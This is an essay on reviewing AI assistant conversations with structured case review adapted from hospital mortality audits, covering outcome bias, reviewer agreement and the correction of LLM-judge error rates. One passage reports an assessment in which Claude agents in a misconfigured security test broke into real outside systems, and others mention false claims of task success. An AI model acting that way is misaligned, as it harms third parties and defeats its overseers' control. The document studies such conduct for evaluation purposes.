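*A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013) describes two established methods and develops a third. In review by fixed criteria, which suits large audits, the reviewer checks whether the record contains each item on a list, as a grader does with a rubric. In review by expert judgement (implicit review in the medical literature), the reviewer reads the record and decides how good the care was. This picks up more detail, but critics point to bias and frequent disagreement between reviewers.

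Researchers had already tried to make expert judgement more consistent by giving reviewers a standard form with a rating scale, but a score alone didn't show why the reviewer had chosen it. In Hutchinson and colleagues' method, now called structured judgement review, the reviewer must also write down the reason. The reviewer divides a hospital stay into admission, initial management and later management, then writes a short judgement of each phase and scores it from 1 to 6. A 6 means excellent care, a 4 means satisfactory care with only minor shortcomings, and a 1 means care fell significantly short in a way that harmed the patient or could have done.

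The reviewer also scores the care overall, and this score isn't an average of the scores for each phase. In one case the care was excellent until moments before the patient died, so an average would have hidden the part that mattered most.

The method depends on reviewers stating their judgements explicitly in writing. One reviewer wrote "Pitiful dose of frusemide" about a heart failure patient's treatment, which both identifies the fault and judges it. The same reviewer noted that nobody had tested the patient's blood gases, but left readers to work out that this was bad practice. Hutchinson and colleagues trained their 40 reviewers, all physicians, to make their judgements explicit, and 83 per cent of the 724 judgements on patients who had died were explicit. The scores generally matched the comments, though a few looked too generous for what the reviewer wrote.

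Most of the poor management in these cases came from several smaller errors that added up, and only one case in 12 was mainly due to a single event. A points system would deduct a little for each small error, and the total could still be respectable.

British hospitals adopted the method. The National Mortality Case Record Review Programme's *Using the structured judgement review method* (2016) teaches it to people who review deaths in England and Scotland. The Royal College of Physicians' *Guidance for healthcare organisations* (2024) still includes the form.

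An AI conversation needs different phases. Three that fit most cases are finding the facts, making the decision, and carrying it out and reporting it.

### Choosing cases and gathering the evidence

Few organisations can review everything in depth. In the five English trusts described in *Understanding the factors influencing implementation of a new national patient safety policy in England*, a senior clinician generally screened the records of all deaths. A second senior clinician then fully reviewed unexpected deaths and any deaths whose records raised concerns. For an AI system, triggers for full review could include a complaint, an irreversible action, a failed mandatory criterion, or a claim that the task is complete when the end state shows otherwise.

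Reviewers who use triggers to choose cases find more faults per hour of reading, but the faults are of the kinds that someone expected. Hutchinson and colleagues had reviewers read 1,566 records of patients with heart failure or chronic lung disease, whether or not the patient had died. The reviewers rated overall care below satisfactory in 311 of them. The patient survived in 290 of those, so a review that used death as its only trigger would have missed 93 per cent of the cases of poor care.

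Human screeners also miss cases. In one US peer review programme, the first screen failed to flag two of every three records that a separate, more careful review judged below standard. An evaluator should therefore pick some cases at random and count them separately from the triggered ones.

For each case, someone other than the reviewer prepares a file containing the transcript, the full tool log, the end state, and the instructions and stored memory the system was working from. Where possible, the file also includes the user's own account, which the preparer can get through a short phone call or message. The preparer should ask about both the user's situation at the time and what happened next, because the reviewer will need the two answers at different points.

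### Judging the decision before seeing the outcome

Reviewers judge the same decision more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists, who did not know the study's purpose, accounts of 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each account that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. The share of ratings that were "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to temporary.

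People judge decisions by their results even when a bad result can't be a hint of a mistake that the account left out, so the possibility of such a mistake doesn't excuse the anaesthetists. Baron and Hershey (1988) had already shown this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. Their participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the person who made the decision. Some of the decisions were gambles for money, where losing is no evidence that the bet was unwise. Participants still thought better of a decision when it had turned out well.

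The bias doesn't affect every case equally. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* (2024) found it among emergency physicians and general practitioners in three of four written cases. In those three, participants who read about a bad outcome also thought it had been more likely from the start. The fourth was a headache case with a rare bad outcome, and the researchers suggest that outcomes sway reviewers less when the care was excellent. If so, the bias is strongest in doubtful cases, which are the most likely to need review.

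The remedy is to control the order in which the reviewer sees the evidence. The person who prepares the file splits it into three parts, and the reviewer writes a judgement after reading each part, without changing earlier judgements.

1. The first part contains only what the system had: the transcript, the log, the end state, its instructions and its memory. The reviewer scores each phase and lists anything the system should have asked or looked up.
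2. The second part contains facts that were true at the time but that the system did not have, such as a lost job. The reviewer decides whether a reasonable question or search would have found them.
3. The third part contains what happened afterwards. The reviewer may comment on it, but the score stands. If the outcome exposes a fact that the system could have found at the time, the reviewer adds a second score beside the first.

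The reviewer has to list the questions before seeing the hidden facts, because almost any question looks obvious once you know the answer. Sometimes the hidden fact is one that no sensible adviser would have asked about. In that case the system's decision was reasonable, even though it was wrong for this person.

Last, the reviewer records the main reason for the verdict and a better alternative that the system could have carried out with the information and tools available to it. A reviewer who can't name one should reconsider the verdict, because the outcome may have been bad luck.

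Triggers can spoil this arrangement, because a reviewer who knows that a case came from a complaint already knows roughly how it ended. Mixing triggered and random cases without labels mostly prevents this.

### The asthma conversation under review

In the asthma conversation from earlier, the assistant suggested stepping up treatment for someone who couldn't afford the inhaler they already had. Suppose a nurse who specialises in asthma reviews that conversation as part of a random sample. After reading the first part of the file, where money doesn't come up, she writes this (invented) review.

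| Phase | Score | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out the facts | 1 | Never asks how often they use the inhaler. I would want to know that before anything else. |
| Decision | 1 | Right for someone who takes it every day, but nothing here establishes that. Could mean more medicine for someone who isn't taking what they have. |
| Explaining and closing | 6 | Clear warning signs and a sensible deadline for seeing the prescriber. |
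| Overall | 1 | The missing question decides this case. |

The first rubric gave this conversation full marks, but the nurse knows what a good clinician would have asked.

The second part of the file is a note of a phone call in which the person described losing a job and rationing the inhaler. The nurse writes that asking "How often do you use it?" would very likely have revealed this, so the assistant could have known.

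In the third part, she learns that a pharmacist asked about money that same week and arranged a cheaper inhaler, and that the person now sleeps through the night. If she had read this first, she might have concluded that sending the person to a professional was good enough. Her score stays at 1, because the assistant could not have known that the pharmacist would ask.

She writes the better alternative: "Before suggesting stronger treatment, ask how often they use the inhaler and whether anything gets in the way. If it's the price, suggest asking for a generic." A developer can turn that note into a required criterion or a new pair of test cases.

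If the person had never answered the phone, the second and third parts would be empty. The nurse could still say that the assistant recommended a step up without knowing the fact it depended on, but not whether the recommendation was wrong for this person.

Another qualified reviewer might give the conversation a 3 overall because the assistant sent the person to a prescriber, whose job includes asking about use. The written reasons at least show that the two reviewers disagree about how far an assistant may rely on the next professional to catch what it missed.

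### How far reviewers agree

Such disagreements are common. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* reports that Goldman's 1992 meta-analysis of peer review found an average weighted kappa of 0.31, where "weighted" means that near misses count as partial agreement. A later review by Lilford and colleagues found values from 0.32 to 0.70. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 physicians rated 319 cases, and the median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26. Neither years of experience nor previous peer review practice predicted how they scored, so choosing experienced reviewers may not help much.

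Hayward and Hofer subtitled their 2001 study of deaths in US veterans' hospitals "preventability is in the eye of the reviewer". In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (2016), Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues reanalysed 383 reviews by 13 physicians of 111 of those deaths, and added 191 deaths from England and Wales. They found that the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases, was 0.23 in the US data and 0.27 in the British data. The rest of the variation came from some reviewers being harsher than others and from inconsistency between one review and the next.

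In about 9 per cent of individual reviews, the reviewer judged the death probably or definitely preventable. When Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated what a typical reviewer would say with the noise removed, less than 1 per cent of deaths met that standard. When one reviewer called a death preventable, other reviewers would usually have disagreed.

Several independent reviewers can make up for this. Let $r$ be the reliability of one review, so that real differences between cases contribute $r$ of the variation and noise contributes $1-r$. Averaging $k$ independent reviews leaves the real differences alone and divides the noise by $k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

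$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + \frac{1-r}{k}} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.4$ and three reviewers, this is 1.2 divided by 1.8, or 0.67. With six reviewers it is 2.4 divided by 3, or 0.8.

| Reviewers | Reliability if one review has 0.25 | Reliability if one review has 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

A starting value of 0.4 for reliability is fairly optimistic. In *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), a study of records from 313 frail older adults, no judgement about process had a reliability above 0.4. Structured forms and training seem to help somewhat. Hutchinson and colleagues report a reliability of 0.52 for physicians using an early version of their method.

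The number of reviewers a case needs depends on how the verdict will be used. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies and concluded that, at a kappa of 0.35, justifying a sanction or a change in a hospital's procedures would take 8 to 17 reviews of one case. By the formula above, 8 reviews give a reliability of 0.8 and 17 give 0.9. Few AI developers will pay for that many reviews. One reviewer is enough for finding faults worth investigating, because an engineer can check the reviewer's written reason against the log before acting on it. Three reviewers are reasonable when a decision will depend on the score itself, and a dispute over serious harm should have more.

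The formula assumes that reviewers err independently, so they should write down their scores before discussing the case. Agreement reached through discussion can make the scores look more reliable than they are. When 13 physicians rated the quality of care in 95 hospital records and then discussed them in pairs, reliability within pairs rose from 0.35 to 0.58. Reliability across pairs rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, so discussion had mostly made partners agree with each other. Reviewers can still use discussion to point out facts that one of them missed.

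Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the reviewers share. If all six know that the patient died, their average will be reliably too harsh. Running one LLM judge six times has the same weakness, because the runs will tend to repeat that model's errors.

How reliable a review is also depends on what reviewers are asked. The title of a 2018 Dutch study gives its finding: *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible, but the assessment of their preventability is not*. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues call it "a hubristic endeavour" to estimate afterwards the chance that better care would have prevented a death, and would instead ask reviewers how good the care was. Similarly, "How good was this decision, given what the system knew or could have asked?" is a better question for an AI case than "Would a different answer have kept this person out of hospital?"

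### Case review of AI systems

Before Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network, tested AI Consult on thousands of patients, its quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases in which clinicians had used the first version. Each file contained the clinician's notes before the AI responded, the AI's response and the final notes, so a reviewer could see what the clinician had changed. Korom and colleagues report that the team scored the responses from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), giving 64 a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. The remaining case had too little documentation to analyse.

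The team found no unsafe responses, which is reassuring, but the true rate could still have been nearly 4 per cent. The reviewers also worked for the organisation that was building the tool. Their written notes may have been more useful than their scores. In them, the reviewers described many cases in which the AI gave correct, usable advice and the clinician ignored it. An average score above 4 could not have shown this. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice from this version, and they used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then redesigned the tool to run automatically.

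Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) used a more careful design in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, which tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that talked to patients at a Boston clinic before their appointments. They reviewed all 98 cases in which the patient went on to see a clinician. Eight weeks after the visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart, including later test results and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 88 cases (90 per cent), and had put it first in 55.

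Other reviewers judged the quality of the reasoning. Three physicians from a panel of eight rated the possible diagnoses and the management plan from both AMIE and the patient's clinician, without knowing which was which, and the researchers used the median rating. No reviewer assessed the quality of a conversation they had supervised live. AMIE tended to list more diagnoses, so the researchers cut both lists to the same length, and had a language model put both plans into the same template. The reviewers guessed the source correctly 59 per cent of the time, which isn't clearly better than chance.

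The panel found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans. It rated the clinicians' plans higher for practicality and cost-effectiveness, which both depend heavily on the particular patient and clinic. The clinicians had the advantage of meeting the patient. Most of those who answered a survey had also looked at AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand, so the comparison was not fully independent even though the panel was blinded. This exposure also affects the final diagnoses, because no test confirmed them in 52 cases, and some rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list.

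In the same study, a physician watched every conversation, ready to stop it if any of four safety criteria applied. The total number of stops was zero, but that total leaves out three occasions when the supervising physician stepped in to speak to the patient. The physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency in one case, clarified when the patient should seek emergency care in another, and in the third corrected AMIE, which had treated a past operation as upcoming.

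It is harder to judge what a system could have known when the system is an agent. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four security tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic based its judgment on what the models had reason to believe, rather than only on the break-ins or on whether the models had followed instructions. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

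That standard is hard to apply afterward, because anyone who knows the company was real will find the clues more obvious than they were during the test. One safeguard is to show independent reviewers the log up to just before the break-in, mixed with logs from simulated tests, and ask them to pick out the one that involved a real company. If they can't, it would be hard to call the agent reckless.

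### Cost, privacy and subjectivity

Case review is slow. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a 2026 reporting standard, notes that one widely used method of reviewing hospital records limits reviewers to 20 minutes per record. At that pace, 100 cases take one reviewer about 33 hours, or 100 hours in total if three reviewers each read every case. That is a modest amount of work for a company whose assistant advises thousands of people a day, but a small team may manage it only for major releases.

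Reviewers who spend longer on a record often find more, so the time limit may cause them to miss things. A fixed limit would also favour agents with long logs, where faults are easier to miss. A language model can save time by finding the passages relevant to each claim, as long as the reviewer can still open the rest of the log.

Privacy is harder, because reviewers often need the details that identify a person to judge whether the advice suited them. In the Boston study, patients gave written consent. A hospital employee then removed identifying information from each transcript by hand, and a second person checked the result before it went to Google. Reviewers can usually do without names and dates, but "lost their job when the warehouse closed" explains the unused inhaler and also narrows down who the person is. One solution is to let a few reviewers, bound by confidentiality, read the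 full file inside the organisation, and to release only the score, the reason and the better alternative. The evaluator should also ask permission before contacting a user for their account of what happened.

The low reliability figures support the charge of subjectivity. Graders agree much more when they use a rubric, but partly because its questions are easier. Any two graders will agree that the asthma reply mentioned inhaler technique. Whoever chose the rubric's items and weights also made a judgement, and nobody who sees only the final percentage can argue with it. A developer can dispute a written reason. People do dispute such verdicts, and the Dutch researchers describe professionals who challenged a review committee's judgement instead of looking at the case.

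Reviewers' standards can also drift. Hogan and colleagues' reviewers judged 5.2 per cent of deaths avoidable in 2009 and 3.0 per cent in 2012/13. Care may have improved, but the patients also seemed sicker, the wording of the question had changed, and reviewers may have become more reluctant to criticise colleagues. An evaluator who wants to compare this year's reviews with last year's should keep the form the same and mix some of last year's cases in with the new ones.

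Reviewers should also record degrees of confidence instead of a plain yes or no. In *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) imagine 100 deaths that each had a 20 per cent chance of being preventable. Better care would have prevented about 20 of them, but a cut-off at 50 per cent would count none as preventable. If each chance were 60 per cent, the same cut-off would count all 100, although better care would have prevented only about 60.

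A British government plan to rank hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year drew criticism because it would review too few deaths at each hospital. Each of about 160 hospitals would have 13 deaths reviewed, and fewer than one of those would be avoidable. Even if half of the reviewed deaths at every hospital were avoidable, chance alone would give about eight hospitals a count of 10 or more out of 13. A developer who compares two assistants by reviewing a dozen conversations from each would make the same mistake.

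## Combine automated scores with reviewed cases

An LLM judge can score every conversation, but if it is biased, scoring more of them won't remove the bias. Reviewers have time for only a few conversations but can learn a lot about each. If they assess some of the conversations the judge scored, the evaluator can measure the judge's errors and correct the overall score.

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations in a month and a judge flags 800 of them (8 per cent) as unsuitable. Some of those flags will be wrong, and some of the 9,200 conversations the judge passed will be unsuitable. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 8 per cent.

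### The sampling plan

1. Run the judge on every conversation, with its instructions and its threshold for a flag already fixed. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises developers to tune the judge on different conversations from those the reviewers will see, because otherwise its errors will look smaller than they are.
2. Draw one random sample from the flagged conversations and another from the unflagged ones.
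3. Mix the samples and give them to reviewers without the judge's verdicts. The reviewers should have evidence from outside the transcript where possible.
4. Use the reviewers' verdicts to estimate how many conversations in each group are unsuitable, and from that the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
5. Correct the overall rate.
6. Draw new samples when the assistant's model, its users or the judge changes.

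The plan works equally well if the flags come from a text classifier, such as one that detects false success. In this invented example, reviewers read 500 of the 10,000 conversations.

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Unsuitable in sample | Estimated unsuitable in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 82 (41%) | 328 |
| Not flagged | 9,200 | 300 | 7 (2.3%) | 215 |

An estimated 543 conversations, or 5.4 per cent, were unsuitable. The judge flagged 328 of them, so its sensitivity is about 60 per cent. It passed about 8,985 of the 9,457 suitable conversations, a specificity of 95 per cent.

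Calculating sensitivity directly from the samples would give 92 per cent, because the judge flagged 82 of the 89 unsuitable conversations that reviewers found. This figure is too high. The reviewers read a quarter of the flagged conversations but only 3 per cent of the others, so each miss they found represents many more among the conversations they didn't read.

*Novel methodology to measure pre-procedure antimicrobial prophylaxis* makes a similar mistake in evaluating a program that searched US veterans' records for antibiotics given before heart-device procedures. Reviewers confirmed the program's result in 48 of the 50 cases where it had found an antibiotic and in 10 of the 50 where it had not. The paper reports these shares as a sensitivity of 96 per cent and a specificity of 20 per cent. Sensitivity is about 90 per cent and specificity about 41 per cent when the two groups are weighted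 by size.

### The correction formula

Let $f$ be the share of conversations that the judge flags and $\theta$ the share that are truly unsuitable. Flags come from unsuitable conversations that the judge catches and suitable ones that it flags by mistake:

$$f = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

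With 8 per cent of conversations flagged, 60 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, the estimated share of unsuitable conversations is 0.03 divided by 0.55, or about 5.5 per cent. In a set of 10,000, that is about 545 unsuitable conversations, of which the judge flagged 327 and missed 218. The other 473 flags, 5 per cent of the 9,455 suitable conversations, are false alarms. They make up more than half of all flags, despite the 95 per cent specificity, because suitable conversations far outnumber unsuitable ones.

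Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

In the month of the review, the formula gives the same answer as the table above, apart from rounding, but it is useful in later months. If the judge flags 10 per cent of conversations the next month, the corrected rate is 9.1 per cent. The flagged share has risen by a quarter, but the estimated share of unsuitable conversations has risen by two thirds. The corrected rate is right only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

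### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the seven unsuitable conversations found among the 300 unflagged ones. Seven in 300 is compatible with a true share between about 1.1 and 4.7 per cent, so the judge could have missed anywhere from 100 to 440 conversations, and its sensitivity could be anywhere from 43 to 76 per cent. The next table shows how the answer changes across this range when specificity is held at 95 per cent.

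| Sensitivity | Corrected rate | Unsuitable conversations missed |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 7.5% | 412 |
| 60% | 5.5% | 218 |
| 75% | 4.3% | 107 |

Errors in specificity matter even more. If sensitivity is 60 per cent, the corrected rate is 3.7 per cent when specificity is 94 per cent and 7.1 per cent when it is 96 per cent. If specificity were 92 per cent, false alarms would account for every flag.

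*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that scoring more conversations with the automated judge makes the flagged rate more precise but leaves the uncertainty about the judge's errors unchanged.

A similar problem arose in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), which estimates how many of a benchmark's 508 database questions have faulty reference answers. Reviewers found faults in 40 of the 73 questions an automatic check had flagged, and in 8 of 40 it had examined but not flagged. A third group contained questions the check had never examined. Weighting the three groups by size gave an overall rate of 17.5 per cent, with an interval from 12.2 to 22.8. Three quarters of the variance came from the third group.

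In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used much the same sampling plan on transcripts of AI agents. They used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges to look for four kinds of benchmark flaw, such as a broken tool or an answer left where the agent could find it. They aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark, then weighted the results. GPT-5.4 caught 93 per cent of the cases where an agent could pass by guessing. Sonnet caught 17 per cent of the tool failures, with an interval from 0 to 46 per cent.

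Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of sensitivity needs about 100 confirmed flaws. If one transcript in ten has a flaw, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find that many. Even with the flagged cases, they struggled to reach 100.

Their reviewers could also see the judges' output, which helped them find flaws but may have biased them towards the judges' opinions. A reviewer can avoid this by recording a verdict before reading the judge's reasons, then adding a second verdict if those reasons reveal something new.

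Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the unflagged group. If reviewers wrongly call 2 per cent of suitable conversations unsuitable, they would add about 180 false misses to the 218 real ones among 9,200 unflagged conversations. Because single reviews are unreliable, at least two more people should independently read any unflagged conversation that the first reviewer calls unsuitable.

### Why reviewing only flagged cases is not enough

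An evaluator who reviewed only the 200 flagged conversations in the example would learn that 41 per cent of the flags were right, but nothing about the conversations the judge missed. The judge could have missed 20 or 2,000, and the result would be the same.

*Validating adverse events in administrative healthcare data in Ireland* compared hospitals' coded data with a review of patients' charts. The codes were right 84.6 per cent of the time when they indicated an adverse event, but they caught only 38.1 per cent of the admissions in which one had occurred. Even so, 24 of the 56 validation studies in *A scoping review of the methodological approaches used in retrospective chart reviews* selected only flagged charts.

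Reviewing a few unflagged cases is not enough either. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, imagine 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 91 per cent of cancers, but correcting for those who did not have one reduces this to 57 per cent. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 77 per cent, and if they had found only one, it would have been 87 per cent.

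Even if all 300 unflagged conversations in the sample were suitable, up to 1.2 per cent of all unflagged conversations could still be unsuitable. That is about 110 conversations, so the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 75 per cent.

### When high agreement misleads

Evaluators often report the rate at which a judge and reviewers agree. In the example, the judge gives the right verdict on about 93 per cent of the 10,000 conversations, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 94.5 per cent. When unsuitable conversations are rare, agreement mostly measures how often the judge passes suitable ones. Kappa is more informative, at about 0.45 for the first judge and 0 for the second.

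A related problem arises when nearly every conversation scores well. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that explain hospital discharge instructions, physicians and the judge gave most conversations a 4 or 5 for quality. Their absolute agreement was therefore high, but they disagreed about which conversations were better, and the correlation between their rankings was only about 0.28.

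Agreement between the judge and reviewers also can't reveal a mistake they share. A judge and a reviewer who both read only the transcript might both pass the asthma conversation. The correction formula would then estimate how many conversations look unsuitable to a reader of transcripts. If such readers notice two thirds of the unsuitable conversations and raise no false alarms, a corrected rate of 5.5 per cent means a true rate of about 8.2 per cent.

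The study of veterans' records avoided this mistake because its reviewers could read scanned paper records that the program could not search. In 28 of the 40 cases where the program had missed an antibiotic, the only evidence was in those scans. The reviewers would have missed those antibiotics too if they had worked from the searchable text.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. Reviewers read a random sample of all conversations, and the evaluator adds the average difference between their verdicts and the judge's to the judge's overall rate:

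$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = f + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - \hat y_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of reviewed conversations, $y_j$ is 1 if the reviewer finds conversation $j$ unsuitable, and $\hat y_j$ is 1 if the judge flags it. Suppose reviewers find 27 unsuitable conversations in a random sample of 500, and the judge flags 40 of the same 500. The judge's rate is too high by 13 in 500, or 2.6 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 5.4 per cent.

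A refined version, PPI++, weights the judge's verdicts by how useful they are. If the judge is poor, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the reviewers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than the correction formula in large samples. The table applies their variance formulas, and those of Lee and colleagues, to the judge in the example.

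| How the evaluator uses 500 reviews | Margin of error around 5.5% |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the judge | ±2.0 points |
| Random sample, plain PPI | ±2.4 points |
| Random sample, PPI++ | ±1.8 points |
| 200 flagged and 300 unflagged, weighted by group size | ±1.7 points |
| Correction formula, with errors measured earlier on 250 suitable and 250 unsuitable conversations | ±4.8 points |

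Plain PPI does worse than ignoring the judge, because this judge is wrong about 7 per cent of conversations, and fewer than that are unsuitable. The other two methods that use new reviews improve only slightly on the reviewers' sample. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. None of the seven judges they tested there was accurate enough for the correction formula to improve on human votes alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

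The formula's wide margin comes mostly from uncertainty about specificity. Measuring the judge's errors on 450 suitable and 50 unsuitable conversations would narrow the margin to ±3.8 points.

Arawjo gives a rule for deciding whether a judge is worth using with PPI++. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the reviewers', $m$ reviews out of $N$ conversations are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)}$$

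reviews without a judge. He recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The judge in the example has a $\rho^2$ of 0.21, which makes 500 reviews worth about 626. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition under comparison, but rare faults need far more. A random sample of 30 conversations would contain one or two unsuitable ones.

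### Comparing two systems

Lee and colleagues defend the correction formula because it stays accurate when the share of bad conversations changes, whereas PPI then needs new labels. But they assume the judge makes the same errors on new conversations as on old ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when those errors change.

He compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but it was 12.7 points behind in one judge's raw scores and 33 points behind after applying the correction formula with one set of error rates for both models. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones: sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Since the formula divides by this number, a low value magnifies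 any error. With PPI++ and separate labels for each model, Gemma came out ahead, but by 14.9 points, far more than the actual 4.8.

This is another reason, besides the Penda results, to measure the judge's errors separately for each system. Fiedler recommends making weaker claims if the errors differ between systems.

Arawjo describes a false finding that the usual precautions did not prevent. Six judge models graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average agreed well with human raters (kappa 0.66). A standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics ($p = 0.00019$), but the human grades for all 860 essays showed no significant difference ($p = 0.47$). The judges had marked one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low, and with so many essays this small bias looked like a real effect. A PPI-corrected test, with 30 human-graded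 essays per topic, found no significant difference.

In his simulations with rating scales, such false findings were most likely when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9. This is probably because a judge's remaining bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when its random error is small.

### How well judges match experts

Across 13 health studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), LLM judges agreed with experts in 66 to 96 per cent of cases, with a median of 83 per cent. The rate also depends on how agreement is defined. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51 per cent.

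Automated judges do best on narrow questions that the text can answer. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 did tasks such as listing the diagnoses in a reply and finding a given diagnosis's position in the list. A clinician's check showed that at least 95 per cent of what it reported was right, and that it found at least 96 per cent of what it should have. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a panel of three automated judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on whether a model had given in to a patient (kappa 0.94 and 0.96). They agreed less on whether a refusal was appropriate (kappa 0.87 and 0.77). The panel approved 56 per cent of conversations on that measure, and the physicians approved 50 and 44 per cent.

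Broader judgements give mixed results. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), GPT-5.4's ratings of communication skills were about as close to the consensus as those of the better human raters. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which more than 400 physicians rated real cases very differently from AI evaluators. In another study it cites, the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and combining several judges helped little. *AI Consilium* recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion. This fits the Penda study, where the models' agreement with physicians varied by part of the visit.

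A judge may agree poorly with human raters because the raters disagree with each other. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), human raters hardly agreed about how natural or fluent 12 practice consultations were, so no judge could have matched them reliably.

### What to leave to the judge

These results suggest using an LLM judge to assess what the text contains and a human reviewer to assess whether the decision suited the person. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that varying the share of cases people review saves the most work when a judge predicts human ratings well on some dimensions and poorly on others. The evaluator can then shift reviews to the dimensions where the judge predicts poorly.

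| Conversation | Who should assess it |
|---|---|
| The question is whether a required statement or step appears in the text | The judge, with a random sample for reviewers |
| The assistant claims an action that a database can confirm | A program that checks the database |
| The right advice depends on the person's health, money or wishes | A reviewer, for as many as time allows |
| The judge answers "Unknown", or two judges disagree | A reviewer |
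| Someone complained, or the assistant did something irreversible | A reviewer, every time |
| The model, users or judge recently changed | The judge, with a new random sample for reviewers before anyone relies on the corrected rate |

Error estimates need random samples, so they should exclude reviews of complaints and other specially chosen cases. Anthropic suggests reading a sample of transcripts every week, and those reviews can be used in the estimates if the transcripts are chosen at random.

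The asthma conversation belongs in the third row, but a judge could still pick out every conversation where someone asks for stronger medicine. The evaluator could treat those as a separate group, review a larger share of them, and weight the results by the group's size.

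## What happens when the score becomes a target

An evaluator can measure a judge's errors and correct for them, but the correction fails if the errors change. They are likely to change once people or models earn rewards for scoring well, because changing the record may be the easiest way to raise the score.

American doctors came under such a reward in 1995, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, tied payment to documentation. *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, an article about neurology notes, explains that the payment for a visit depended on how many listed elements the note contained. Berdahl and colleagues, whose observers could not confirm many of the examinations in emergency notes, took their list of body systems from these rules.

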